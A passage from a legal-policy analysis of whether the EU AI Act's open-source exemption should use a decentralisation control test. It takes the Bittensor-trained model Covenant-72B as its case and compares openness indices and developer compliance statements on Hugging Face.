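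2. The participant's software works out how far each weight has moved. It keeps only the largest changes, rounds them and uploads the result, which is less than a hundredth of the original size.
3. A *validator*, whose job is to check other people's work, applies some of these updates to the model one at a time and measures whether each makes it better at predicting text.
4. The validator picks up to 20 of the best updates.
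5. Every participant downloads the chosen updates and applies their average, so that all of them begin the next round with the same model.

A participant could try to get paid for copying someone else's update. To catch this, the validator compares how much an update improves the model on the participant's assigned data with how much it improves the model on other data. An update that helps more on the other data gets a negative score. The software also rescales the updates so that no single participant can dominate the average.

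The validator posts its scores on the blockchain, and the network uses them to decide how many tokens to pay each participant. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper about a much smaller model, gives the payment formula, which subtracts the lowest score from everyone's and squares the result. Three participants who beat the lowest score by 3, 2 and 1 points would get 64%, 29% and 7% of the reward, compared with 50%, 33% and 17% under a proportional split. The formula is meant to make combining ten chips into one strong entry more profitable than registering ten weak ones. In that earlier run, the validator with the most tokens at stake alone decided whose updates counted.

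*Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (Maymin, 2026) reports that the people who do the training receive 41% of a subnet's token payments, validators another 41%, and the subnet's owner 18%.

At least 70 participants contributed to Covenant-72B, with an average of 16.9 updates merged per round. Lidin and colleagues counted network identities and treat 70 as a minimum because an identity can change hands, but one person could presumably also have held several identities.

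Covenant AI kept directing the training run after it began. It lengthened the schedule when fewer participants joined than planned, and reduced the size of the steps between rounds when progress slowed near the end. It then fine-tuned a chat version outside the network. The company published both versions and intermediate copies under an Apache licence.

### Training compute and the exemption

Covenant-72B has 72.7 billion parameters and trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, so the usual rule of thumb gives:

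6 × (72.7 × 10^9) × (1.1 × 10^12) ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 operations

This training compute is nearly five times the Commission's indicative threshold for a general-purpose model and about a twentieth of the threshold for systemic risk. Fine-tuning adds roughly 1%.

Rejected updates raise the question of whether discarded computation counts towards the thresholds, which doesn't come up with an ordinary developer. An average of 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, and the run discarded about 30% of the updates. For a model without systemic risk, the European Commission counts only computation that directly contributes to changing the parameters, which seems to exclude the discarded work. If the rejected participants processed as much data as the others, including their work would bring the total to about 7 × 10^23, still between the two thresholds.

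The model probably qualifies for the exemption. Its Apache licence grants the four rights, the weights are public, and the paper describes the architecture and reports tests of what the model can do. The network pays contributors in tokens during training, but the Commission's conditions on monetisation concern what people must give in return for the model, and downloaders give nothing. Covenant AI also named its main source of data and released intermediate copies of the model, though the exemption requires neither.

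### Who is the provider?

Even the provider of an exempt model must write a copyright policy and a training summary. When a consortium develops a model, its coordinator is usually the provider under paragraph 51 of the guidelines, though the European Commission decides case by case.

| Who took part | What they did | Likely status |
|---|---|---|
| Covenant AI | Designed the model, chose the data, steered the run and published the result | Provider |
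| Participants with chips | Trained on the data assigned to them | Contributors |
| Validators | Scored and selected updates under the subnet's rules | Contributors |
| Opentensor Foundation, which maintains Bittensor | Supplied the network that paid everyone | Supplier of infrastructure |

Covenant AI is the provider whether one regards it as the developer or as a consortium's coordinator. The Act's definition of a provider doesn't mention who pays for the work, so this holds even though the network paid the participants in newly created tokens and Covenant AI could say it never hired them.

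The answer would be much less clear for a network with no coordinator. Suppose token holders vote on the architecture and data, anonymous participants train the model, and somebody uploads the weights under a pseudonym. The uploader may have put the model on the market without developing it. The Commission could treat the group as the provider, because the Act's definition extends to an "agency or other body", but it would still need to find a member who could write the two documents or pay a fine. The people who sued bZx DAO and Lido faced the same difficulty.

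A business that built such a model into a product would not automatically take on the provider's duties. Under the guidelines, it becomes the model's provider if it modifies the model significantly or if the original developer has clearly excluded the EU market. Neither rule was written for cases where the developer is missing. MiCA has a recital on services without an intermediary, but the guidelines have no equivalent for models without a provider, so the duties might exist with nobody to carry them out.

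### Covenant AI's departure from Bittensor

On 9 April 2026, about a month after the paper appeared, Covenant AI announced that it was leaving the network. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, called Bittensor's promise that no single entity controls it "a lie". He alleged that Jacob Steeves, a co-founder of Bittensor, kept effective control of the three-person group that approves changes to the network and made changes whenever he chose. Dare also accused Steeves of punishing Covenant AI by suspending token payments to its subnets, removing its power to moderate its community channels, retiring its infrastructure and selling its tokens at damaging moments.

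Steeves replied the next day, as reported in The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He wrote that he could not suspend payments and had no privileges beyond an ordinary token holder's. He said he had sold some of Covenant AI's subnet tokens because the subnets were not running, and that the sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He admitted temporarily stopping Dare from deleting what he called honest criticism in one channel, and said he did not know what the charge about infrastructure meant. He did not answer the claim that he controlled the group of three.

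The two accounts of the payments may partly describe the same events. Each subnet has its own token, which people buy from a pool with TAO, Bittensor's main currency. The pools set prices by the same formula as early Uniswap, so selling enough subnet tokens to take 200 TAO out of a pool holding 10,000 TAO lowers the token's price by about 4%. Maymin, who discloses that he co-owns a Bittensor project, explains that since late 2025 a subnet's share of new tokens has also depended on how much TAO flows in and out of it. A large investor can therefore reduce a subnet's income just by selling. It is unclear whether sales as small as those Steeves described could have had much effect.

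TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism* reported that people in the community also questioned Dare's motives, wondering whether he was a whistleblower or had carried out a "rug pull", crypto slang for founders who cash out and abandon their investors.

### Whether Bittensor would pass a control test

Bittensor's own documentation describes central control, so a regulator would not have to decide which founder was right. Bittensor's *Governance* explains that software upgrades and other privileged changes go through a "Triumvirate" holding three Opentensor Foundation keys, and that token holders have no on-chain vote. According to a roadmap from Bittensor (2026), any two keys are enough, and the foundation appointed the keyholders and has kept "careful operational control" since the beginning. The foundation also controls which computers add new entries to the blockchain.

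In one respect token holders have less power than before, because Bittensor has removed its "Senate". Under the rules in Bittensor's *Governance* (2024), this group, drawn from the validators with the most tokens behind them, had to approve the Triumvirate's proposals. Under the replacement proposed in Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026), up to 32 large token holders and subnet owners could cancel a proposal that the Triumvirate had approved, if at least 51% voted against it. The plan was not yet in operation in mid-2026.

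The Danish FSA would probably find that the foundation controls Bittensor, since its appointees can rewrite the core software. The network would also fail the House bill's governance condition if the three keyholders count as under common control. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, the network counts as centralised if the foundation directs the keyholders, because one party can then change the software. If the keyholders are independent, a change takes two parties, which the rule accepts.

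Steeves's position is harder to assess. BSCN reports that he resigned as the foundation's chief executive in February 2026 but indicated that day-to-day development would continue as before. A test of formal powers might therefore miss him, but if Dare's account is correct, the FATF's "sufficient influence" test could cover him even without a title.

Steeves later acknowledged that Bittensor is not decentralised in the way Bitcoin is. According to TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Roadmap to a 1,000-Year Intelligence Federation*, he argued that decentralising too early locks in mediocrity, and pointed out that Bitcoin's creator also ran it centrally at first. This may be a good reason for keeping control, but it would not help under the Danish principles, which judge a service as it stands. Bittensor's plans to give up control are also not new, as the Opentensor Foundation (2023) had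 already stated in a roadmap for 2023 and 2024 that it aimed to "slowly release control" of the protocol.

Letting token holders decide might not spread power very far either. Lui and Sun (2025) found in *Bittensor Protocol* that the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the staked tokens in the median subnet. Their data end in February 2025, just before Bittensor introduced separate subnet tokens. Lui and Sun both work for FLock.io, another decentralised AI project.

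Failing a control test would not by itself mean that Bittensor needs a licence. MiCA covers crypto services, and rewarding people for training a model is not obviously one of them. The pools where people swap TAO for subnet tokens are more likely to count as one. Unlike Tornado Cash's pools, they run on software that somebody can still change, so a supervisor could expect the foundation to make them comply.

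### An open model from a centrally run network

Who controls Bittensor does not affect Covenant-72B's exemption. People who have downloaded the model may use, change and sell it under the Apache licence. If a court found that Steeves had controlled the network all along, they would keep those rights and the weights would still be public. A model released for research only would not qualify, even if a perfectly decentralised network had trained it.

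The network's controllers have more influence over whether anyone trains a successor there. Participants have little reason to run eight expensive chips for a subnet that no longer pays them, and Covenant AI has said it will continue its work outside Bittensor. Another team could continue training from one of the published intermediate copies, but it would need to find its own participants and a way to pay them.

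## What a control test would decide for AI models, and whether its reasons carry over

Covenant-72B probably keeps its exemption no matter who controls Bittensor. It might lose the exemption under a control test, but a supervisor would first have to decide what the developer must not control. A company may have no control over the copies people have downloaded, yet run the most popular hosted version and decide alone what to train next.

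Nobody seems to have proposed replacing the conditions in Article 53(2) with a test like MiCA's. The nearest precedent comes from the Digital Chamber, an American crypto trade association. Writing for it, Jean-Philippe Beaudet argues that AI legislation should take its concept of "open AI" from the blockchain industry. Beaudet divides an AI system into computing power, data, models and applications, and accepts that each may be open or decentralised to a different degree. But Beaudet wants recognition for AI built on blockchains, and doesn't suggest taking an exemption away from developers who keep control. A proposal from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) would make the rules for the most advanced AI depend mainly on features of the company behind a model, such as its annual research spending. Like a control test, it looks at the developer, but its purpose is to decide which companies should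 have more duties.

### Six models under both tests

The table shows the results of applying a control test separately to released copies, the hosted service and future models. Under this test, anything controlled by an identifiable person or group does not qualify for the exemption. A dagger marks each result that conflicts with the current exemption.

| Model | Released copy | Hosted service | Future models | Exempt now? |
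|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Not controlled † | Controlled | Controlled | No, because of its licence |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Not controlled | Controlled † | Controlled † | Probably |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Not controlled † | Controlled | Controlled | Very likely not, because of its training compute |
| OLMo | Not controlled | Controlled † | Controlled † | Probably |
| Claude | Controlled, as Anthropic has released no copy | Controlled | Controlled | No |
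| Covenant-72B | Not controlled | Controlled † | Controlled † | Probably |

OLMo is a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit that publishes its training data and code as well as the weights. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) describes Ai2's models as fully open source. OLMo might not need the exemption, because a research institute that gives a model away may not be doing so as a commercial activity.

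Meta cannot switch off a copy of Llama 4 on somebody else's computer. If a supervisor considered only that, Meta would gain an exemption that it now lacks because of its licence. If the supervisor also counted legal powers, such as Meta's right to refuse a licence to its largest rivals, the copy would count as controlled and Meta would remain outside the exemption. Under the House bill's approach, Meta would probably be refused the exemption, because one of the bill's conditions is that nobody can unilaterally exclude outsiders.

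Moonshot cannot recall copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro either, so the model passes in the first column. Its current obstacle is the compute threshold, which is unrelated to openness. A law that replaced only the licence conditions with a control test would presumably keep that threshold, so Moonshot would not benefit.

The conflicts over hosted services all arise because the host, whether DeepSeek, Ai2 or anyone running Covenant-72B, can filter the answers, raise the price or close the service. Somebody has to run the computers, so a control test applied to hosted services would deny the exemption to every model offered online. The Danish FSA avoids this problem in crypto by judging each part of a service separately, which works because a MiCA licence covers a particular service. But the AI Act's documentation duties concern a model, and the provider either has to write the documentation or doesn't.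 A hosted chatbot is in any case an AI system, and AI systems have their own rules.

If the test were applied to future models, only developers that have stopped making models could pass it. DeepSeek decides whether R1 gets a successor and whether anyone may download it. Covenant AI can design its next model for another network. Ai2's users depend on their developer least, since anyone with enough money could repeat or extend OLMo's training, but only Ai2 decides what the next OLMo will be. It would also be odd to base such a test on the Danish principles, which disregard a company's plans.

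A stricter supervisor could consider the copies, the service and the future models together. The Danish FSA calls a service partially decentralised if it uses smart contracts but a legal entity controls it, and such a service needs a licence. By analogy, DeepSeek's published weights would not make up for its control of everything else, and all six models would fail the test. So a control test would exempt either every downloadable model in the table or none of them, whereas the present exemption at least distinguishes Llama 4 from DeepSeek-R1.

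Timing also makes a control test harder to apply to model weights than to smart contracts. The Danish FSA judges a service when it becomes available to the public, and a smart contract's developers can give up their admin key before then. A model's developer gives up control by publishing the weights. Until then it normally has the only copy, although every participant in Covenant-72B's training held the current version. A supervisor could therefore find either that DeepSeek fully controlled R1 when it put the model on the market or that it lost control at that moment.

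### What a control test might catch

One argument for a control test is that labels are easy to adopt. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) makes this point about another phrase in MiCA's recital 22, which keeps tokens without an "identifiable issuer" outside the rules for issuers. If the phrase meant only that nobody knew the issuer's name, any fraudster could escape those rules with a pseudonym. A more convincing reading, according to the post, is that "not identifiable" means much the same as "fully decentralised".

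However, calling a model open-source now does little by itself to qualify its developer for the exemptions. Before the Commission published its guidelines, De Gregorio worried that a strict reading of "free and open-source" would exclude most open-weight models, while a loose one would let risky models escape scrutiny. The guidelines now specify which licence terms and ways of earning money disqualify a provider.

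*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) examines "avoision", conduct that complies with the letter of a law but defeats its purpose. A control test would miss some forms of it. For example, a developer might publish a model that costs too much for most people to run, or leave out the safety tools that a business would need to use it in the EU. Neither would give the developer any more power over copies of the model, so the test would not detect them.

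Supporters could also argue that facts about control are harder to fake than a label. This is largely true on Ethereum, where specialists can examine a contract for an admin key. It may be true of AI models too, but control over them is much harder to check because there is no equivalent public record. To find out who controls DeepSeek's next model, the AI Office would need contracts, budgets and internal decisions, some of them in China, whereas it can read R1's licence online.

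The best argument for the test is that users can depend on a developer even when its licence is open. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) places DeepSeek, Llama, Mistral and Qwen in a category called "open platform", in which firms publish weights but keep "chokepoints" and users remain dependent. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues more generally that sharing only one part of an AI system is fragile. If many people pool their computers to train a model and somebody then withholds the weights, the contributors do not share control of the model. Yew and colleagues add that a company can use an open release to "own the ecosystem", since outsiders improve the design and the company can easily bring their improvements into its own products.

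An openness test does not measure this dependence, but refusing the exemption would do little to reduce it. Suppose a German software company has built its products on R1 and wants a say in whether DeepSeek publishes a successor. If DeepSeek lost the exemption, it would have to write documentation and appoint a representative in the EU, but its control over that decision would not change.

Financial supervisors have experience with control tests, and much of the Danish checklist could be adapted for AI. But the results of these tests can be unpredictable. Judge Failla handled both Roman Storm's prosecution and the lawsuit over scam tokens on Uniswap, and Morris thinks she reached drastically different conclusions about what counts as control. The law firm CMS expects terms such as "decentralisation" to keep needing new guidelines. The FATF's member countries have also struggled to apply its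 guidance.

### Two exemptions with different purposes

Chambers' *Blockchain & Crypto-Assets 2026* (2026) explains that MiCA's exclusion fits cases where nobody can carry out the duties. The MFSA's *Discussion Paper on Decentralised Finance* (2026), from Malta's financial supervisor, likewise describes the missing intermediaries as regulatory "entry points".

Blockworks' *EU's MiCA regulation defers decisions on DeFi* quotes a less principled explanation for the exclusion, which is that EU policymakers made "a conscious political decision" to wait while the market was small. If that was the main reason, the exclusion only postpones a decision and provides no principle to use in a law on AI.

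All six models in the table have a known provider. The AI Act exempts some of these providers from some obligations, partly to encourage innovation and partly because publication replaces some of the paperwork. Neither reason depends on whether the provider has given up control.

The waived duties don't depend on control over released copies either. DeepSeek could write technical documentation for R1 today without recovering any copies, because it only needs to know how it trained and tested the model. It could also explain the model to businesses that build on it and appoint a representative without recovering them. By contrast, a developer who has given up control of a crypto exchange could not carry out MiCA's duties.

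Control matters much more for duties that the exemption never lifts, such as reporting serious incidents or carrying out a recall, because a provider can do little about copies on other people's machines. De Gregorio argues that requirements to monitor or control a model's use implicitly favour closed models for this reason. A control test could reasonably help decide what the AI Office should expect of a provider after release. The 2026 amendment to the Act already moves towards such a test by referring to providers "retaining effective control" of systems that could generate abusive images.

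Coin Center's *Software is Speech* observes that financial regulation has traditionally applied where somebody takes charge of another person's affairs, through custody, control or delegated judgement. Coin Center uses this to argue against regulating software developers as if they were intermediaries, but this also explains why control matters so much in finance. A company that holds a customer's crypto-assets can lose them or refuse to return them, while Ai2 holds nothing that belongs to the people who download OLMo. A hosted model is closer to the financial case because its users rely on continued access, which, as Galaxy points out, a third party can cut off with little notice.

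A supporter might propose adding a control test to the publication conditions instead of replacing them. This would avoid rewarding closed models, but it would only remove the exemption from developers who keep control after publishing everything the Act requires. If their documentation is still needed, the reason must be that the published material is incomplete, which is equally true of a developer with no control.

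The mismatch is clearest for a model that nobody controls and nobody can inspect. Pluralis, a start-up, proposes to split a model's weights among the participants in a network so that none holds them all, according to crypto.news' *CoinFund founder says Anthropic order proves AI control risk*. Galaxy reported that Pluralis was conducting an open training run for a model with 8 billion parameters. A model of that size passes the Commission's threshold for a general-purpose model once it has been trained on about 2.1 trillion tokens. If such a model's weights stayed split and the company gave up all power over the network, a control test alone would waive the documentation, even though outsiders could not download or examine the model. The present exemption would not, because the weights are not public.

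If nobody can be found to write that documentation, the Act has a problem that MiCA's recital 22 at least addresses. The question is then whether the model has a provider at all, and a rule for missing providers could deal with that without changing the exemption for known providers.

### Copies that nobody can recall

Released copies of a model pass a control test because nobody can recall them. With Tornado Cash, the Treasury had no owner to put pressure on for the same reason. If a model is dangerous, the fact that nobody can recall it is a reason to take more care before release.

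A control test could favour the less careful developer. Suppose one company publishes its weights immediately and without conditions. Another first gives its weights to 50 identified research groups, under contracts that let it demand their deletion. The first company passes because it has no control after publication. The second fails while its contracts last, although only it could still act on a serious fault.

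Defenders of the exemption usually argue that it covers only models without systemic risk, and that paperwork cannot bring back a released copy anyway. This argument is good for most exempt models, but it relies on the compute threshold to catch the dangerous ones. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has strong hacking skills, and its training compute is far below the threshold. A control test applied to released copies would not help catch such a model, because DeepSeek's inability to recall the weights would count as a reason for exempting it.

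Regulators can lack a single point of control to target even during training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses this as the "no off-switch problem" in peer-to-peer training. Covenant AI steered the training of Covenant-72B, so a regulator could have contacted the company. A run with no coordinator would have a stronger claim to exemption under a control test, but it would also be harder to stop.

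### Safety measures that count as control

The identity checks and safety terms that the guidelines allow give a provider some power over who uses its model and how. Under a control test, that power could count against the provider, so its safest course would be to drop the checks and terms.

*Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of the Reddit forum r/LocalLLaMA, found that members, who run open models on their own computers, regarded the "kill switch" requirements in California's bill SB-1047 as incompatible with open-source distribution. They have a point, because a switch works only while a copy stays connected to it, and anyone with the weights can run them on other software. If a law required such a switch but gave relief only to developers without control, no developer could both comply and qualify for the relief.

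Lawmakers could make an exception for safety, as the Senate Banking Committee's draft does for security councils. A similar exception for AI models might let a developer ask Hugging Face to take down a faulty release, or keep a contractual right to suspend a hosting company after a serious incident.

Such an exception would help, but somebody would have to define its limits. Google, for example, could defend its broad power to restrict older Gemma models as a safety measure. This difficulty already arises under the guidelines with safety terms in licences. A control test would extend it to contracts, access checks and every other way a developer might intervene.

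### Arranging a business around the test

When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create similar plants that did not count as genetically modified. Yew and colleagues use this example to show how firms redesign a product to fit a legal definition. A developer facing a control test could redesign its organisation instead.

Suppose a company transfers the right to train future models to a foundation with five directors. The company appoints only two of them, but it supplies all the engineers and pays the whole computing bill of $50 million a year, so the foundation cannot train anything without it. A test based on board votes would find no control, while a supervisor looking at substance might find control but would have to explain why paying for a project amounts to directing it.

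Openness tests encourage similar behaviour. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) treats openness as a number from 0 (closed) to 1 (everything published without restrictions). A regulator sets the level at which a model counts as open, and a developer whose model falls below it bears the cost of extra duties. When regulation affects the developer's choice, the developer either publishes exactly enough to reach that level or keeps the model closed.

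The point at which the developer is indifferent follows from four effects of opening the model. It loses some of its income from a closed model and pays to document and release it, but gains reputation and saves on hosting. If the model's performance and total revenue both equal 1, and other firms' fine-tuning adds nothing, the formula becomes:

p = θ × (δ + 1 − ε − c)

Here δ is the developer's share of the revenue from a closed model, ε is the gain in reputation and c is the cost of hosting. The 1 is the cost of opening the model fully. With δ = 0.5, ε = 0.15 and c = 0.01, the bracket equals 1.34. If θ is 0.5, the developer opens the model only when the extra duties cost more than 67% of its revenue. If θ is 0.8, that threshold rises to about 107%.

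These numbers are illustrative, and the real duties for an ordinary model surely cost a large developer much less than that. On this reasoning, few companies with a strong model would publish it just to get the exemption. DeepSeek and Ai2 publish theirs anyway, so other motives must matter more than the example allows. But the formula shows that a harder test needs a larger reward. If a control test demanded much more of developers and still waived only the same three duties, it would probably persuade few of them to give up control.

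The two tests also encourage companies to do different things. To pass an openness test, a company has to publish weights and let people use them, which is roughly what the exemption is meant to encourage. Moonshot, for example, could remove the revenue limit from a future model's licence. A company trying to pass a control test may only set up a foundation, which would be less useful than open weights.

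Developers can also structure training to stay below a compute threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports a theoretical result from the research organisation RAND showing that a developer could hide the 5.8 × 10^23 operations used to train the language model BLOOM by splitting them into 58 runs of 10^22 each. If the developer then merged the resulting weights, the split would not reduce the compute counted under the law, because the European Commission includes the compute behind all the weights that go into a combined model. However, the AI Office would still have to discover that the runs belonged together.

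### What each exemption is worth

MiCA's exclusion rules out all of the regulation's duties, so if a supervisor wrongly accepts a service's claim of full decentralisation, its customers lose every protection that MiCA would have given them. A provider that wrongly gets the AI Act's exemption escapes only the documentation duties and, if it is outside the EU, the duty to appoint a representative. A long investigation into who is really in charge is therefore easier to justify for a crypto exchange than for a language model.

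The cost of proving a claim matters most to small projects. Suppose a five-person company trains a model with 7 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens, which takes about 2.1 × 10^23 operations, enough for the model to count as general-purpose. Today the company can choose a standard open-source licence, publish the weights and the required information, and be fairly sure that it qualifies for the exemption. Under a control test it might need a lawyer's opinion on its investors, its hosting contracts and its plans for the next version, and that opinion could cost more than the documentation the exemption would spare it.

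Small developers could get a presumption in their favour, so that only large companies would have to prove their case. But large companies have the lawyers to set up a convincing foundation.

Adan (2026), a crypto industry association, warns that authorities cannot mechanically apply supervision designed for centralised companies to automated protocols. The same caution applies to using tests designed for decentralised protocols on AI models, whose providers are usually known.

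Waiving documentation can still hurt businesses that build on a model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) predicts that documentation will disappear or go out of date as people modify models and release them again. A hospital that buys a system built on the fourth version of somebody's fine-tuned R1 may not be able to find out how DeepSeek tested the original. The hospital needs that information whether or not DeepSeek still has any control over the model.

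## Other ways to look past the licence

A regulator that finds the licence insufficient could look at how much the developer has published, what part each organisation plays in supplying the model, or how dangerous the model is, instead of asking who controls it. The Commission could make some of these changes by rewriting its guidelines, but others would need the European Parliament and the Council to amend the AI Act.

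### Open-washing and attempts to measure it

"Open-washing" means calling a product open while withholding much of what others would need to study or rebuild it. In July 2023 Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) launched a public table comparing the openness of chatbot models, which soon covered more than 50. Their 2024 survey rated 40 text generators described as open, with ChatGPT as a closed comparison. Each feature scored one point if open, half a point if partly open and zero if closed.

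They concluded that openness has many parts and comes in degrees, so a licence or a download link is not enough to make a model open. They also argued that some companies avoid legal and scientific scrutiny by keeping quiet about their training data.

The table grew into the European Open Source AI Index, which had 14 criteria in December 2025. Five cover the availability of data, weights and training code, six documentation, and three access and licensing. According to a copy of the index's instructions on Ecosyste.ms, evaluators mark each criterion as open, partial or closed.

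The table below draws on the European Open Source AI Index's entries for *Apertus* (a model from Swiss public universities), *OLMo*, *DeepSeek V3*, *Kimi K2.5* and *Llama 4*. It gives the index's judgements of each model and the model's position in the index's list of 123 models on 27 August 2026, which appears to run from most to least open. Some of the judgements are about a year older than the positions.

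| Model | Training data | Weights | Training code | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Published and documented | Published, including many intermediate stages | Published | 2nd |
| OLMo | Published and documented | Published | Published | 4th |
| DeepSeek V3 | Undocumented apart from its size and languages | Published | Withheld, with some code for running the model | 74th (V3.2) |
| Kimi K2.5 | No entry | Published for the final model only | None in the repository | 82nd |
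| Llama 4 | Described in general terms | Available after accepting the licence and giving personal details | Withheld, with code for running the model | 86th |

Kimi K2.5 and Llama 4 are only four places apart in the index, although Llama's licence disqualifies it from the exemption and Kimi's modified MIT licence probably would not. The licence is one criterion among many, so generous terms raise a model's rank only slightly. The index mainly measures how well outsiders can study a model, while the exemption in Article 53(2) also depends on what they may do with it.

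A model's rank can also change a great deal. DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 28th in December 2025 to 74th eight months later, though DeepSeek had presumably not withdrawn anything in between. New models had joined the list, and the evaluators may have revised their ratings or how they combine them. Such changes are normal for a research project, but a developer could hardly plan around a legal exemption that depended on its model's rank.

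A second index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis (2025), gives numerical scores. Its *Openness Index Methodology* rates each component from 0 to 3 and converts the total, out of 18, to a scale of 100. OLMo scored 89 (16 points), and no model reached 100.

### Definitions with a pass mark

An exemption could separate models that qualify from those that don't by using the Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition of October 2024. Kalra (2025), in *Weighting Openness Criteria Across Different AI Domains*, summarises it as requiring the weights, the code for training and running the model, and detailed information about the training data, all under approved terms. The information must cover where the data came from and how the developer processed it, but the developer doesn't have to release the data itself.

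The Model Openness Framework, another attempt from 2024, treats completeness (how many components a developer has released) separately from openness (whether their licences are free). It sorts models into three classes:

- **Class III, open model:** the architecture, the final weights, a technical report, test results, and short descriptions of the model and its data, known as a model card and a data card.
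- **Class II, open tooling:** everything in Class III, plus the code for training, running and testing the model, and the test data.
- **Class I, open science:** everything in Class II, plus the training data, the code that prepared it, intermediate weights and a research paper.

The British industry group OpenUK prefers this component-by-component approach. Its July 2026 report, *AI Openness*, says the Open Source Initiative's definition "did not gain support".

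Class III fits the transparency argument for the exemption best. If publication is supposed to replace documentation, a developer should have to publish roughly what the documentation would contain, and test results and a data card cover much of that. DeepSeek V3 would currently fall short because, according to the European index, its model card omits intended uses, biases and risks, and the model has no data sheet. DeepSeek could fix this by writing a few documents, without releasing any training data. A hospital that builds on a DeepSeek model would then have much of the information it needs, although Class III does not specifically require figures on energy use, which the AI Office's documentation includes.

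### The objection about training data

The strict reading of "open source" that worried De Gregorio would disqualify Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek because their developers do not release the training data. De Gregorio attributes the requirement to release this data to the Open Source Initiative, but the Initiative's definition does not include it. Llama 4 and DeepSeek V3 would still fail that definition, because their developers withhold the training code and say little about where the data came from.

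De Gregorio also expects disqualified models to face the full duties for systemic-risk models. But those duties depend on a model's risk, not its licence, so the provider of an ordinary model that lost the exemption would face a much smaller burden.

Still, if the exemption required developers to publish their training data, very few models would qualify. Artificial Analysis found that developers release training data far less often than weights. Some could not lawfully publish theirs because it contains copyrighted books or personal details. If only a few research institutes could use the exemption, it would give companies no reason to make any part of their models open.

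Leaving the data out makes a model harder to check. When Mistral released Mistral Large 3 in December 2025, Liesenfeld (2025) accused the company of open-washing and argued that without documented data, nobody could properly evaluate the model's performance or test its compliance. That goes a bit far, since anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run tests. But they cannot rule out that the training data included the test questions, and even a detailed description of the data might not settle that. Copyright owners face a similar problem in finding out whether a developer used their work.

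### How far guidelines can go

inno3's *Open Source and AI*, an analysis by a French consultancy, objects that Article 53(2)'s short list of what a provider must publish guarantees neither access to the training data nor a practical chance of replicating the model.

The Commission probably could not add training data or training code to the list through guidelines. Recital 104 shows that the lawmakers expected some exempt providers to withhold their data.

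In *France v Commission* (1997), the EU's Court of Justice annulled a Commission communication on pension funds because the text imposed new obligations instead of explaining existing ones. A guideline that required Class I or Class II openness could be annulled on the same ground.

The Commission has more freedom to define the information that Article 53(2) already mentions. It could say, for instance, that adequate information on a model's use includes a model card with test results and known weaknesses. That would move the exemption close to Class III. Requiring a data card or figures on energy use would be harder to derive from the words "architecture" and "usage", so an amendment would be safer.

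Yew and colleagues suggest that technical standards could specify how developers must open a model and which licences count. Such standards mainly help a company show that it has met its duties, so they are an awkward way to decide whether it has those duties. A standard that added conditions to Article 53(2) would face the same objection as a guideline that did so.

Guidelines have some legal effect. Once the Commission has published how it will apply a rule, it cannot simply ignore that policy in one company's case, because EU law protects equal treatment and legitimate expectations. A provider that sold optional support in reliance on the guidelines could cite these principles to challenge a fine, but the Court could still read the Act differently.

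Readers also disagree about what the current guidelines mean. According to inno3, a provider that sells hosting, fine-tuning or API access around its model may lose the exemption, and the boundary is still unclear. The guidelines' own examples suggest that a provider can sell these services if people can also download and run the weights for free. A clearer example in the next version would settle this without changing the law.

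The Commission may not want a narrower exemption in any case. On 3 June 2026 it published an Open Source Strategy, which *The EU Open Source Policy* (Muto, 2026) describes as giving open source a central place.

### What developers write on Hugging Face

Few providers explain in public why they think they qualify for the exemption. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, looked for such explanations on Hugging Face. They collected public model, dataset and demo app repositories created up to 2 September 2026, a month after the Commission's power to fine providers began. They searched the repositories' descriptions (cards), discussions and records of changes for the Act's name or number.

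The search returned 2,000 cards, 73 discussions and 1,259 records of changes. Two people independently labelled every match, agreed on 96% of them and settled the rest by discussion. They discarded more than half as irrelevant or not in English. Many false matches came from the abbreviation "AIA", which is also the code for the Arosi language.

That left 1,394 cards out of about 4.2 million, or one in 3,000, along with 41 discussions and 132 records of changes. On 1,129 of the cards, the owner made a statement about compliance or responsibility, often in a sentence or two, and some passed the responsibility to users. Another 137 cards were for resources about the Act, such as a model trained to answer questions about it.

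Only nine cards claimed that the Act, or part of it, did not apply. One owner's reason was that the model had used fewer than 10^23 operations. The owner treated that figure as a threshold in the Act, but it appears only in the Commission's guidelines. Developers may thus treat non-binding guidance as law.

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suspect that some publishers say nothing because they are relying on the open-source exemption, and that many of them are wrong to rely on it. One earlier study they cite found that fewer than half of the models on the site had a model card, and another found that only 37.8% declared a licence in machine-readable form. A model with no licence at all cannot meet Article 53(2), because nobody has permission to use it.

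But the low count does not measure how many providers break the law. Most of the three million model repositories probably contain narrow models, copies or small modifications, whose publishers have none of the Act's duties for general-purpose models. A provider may also keep its copyright policy on its own website. To measure compliance, researchers would have to check the licence and documents of each model trained with more than 10^23 operations.

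Users don't seem to police one another much either. Users alleged a violation in 15 of the 41 discussions, but one person had started ten of those, and other users reported that person for spam in three.

### Duties that depend on a publisher's role

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, sets security rules for software and connected devices. Its main duties fall on manufacturers, and it covers open-source software only when it is supplied as part of a commercial activity. Signs of commercial activity include charging a price, selling support for more than it costs to provide, using the software as a platform for selling other services, and demanding personal data for purposes unrelated to security or compatibility. A programmer who publishes code for free and earns nothing from it has no duties under the regulation.

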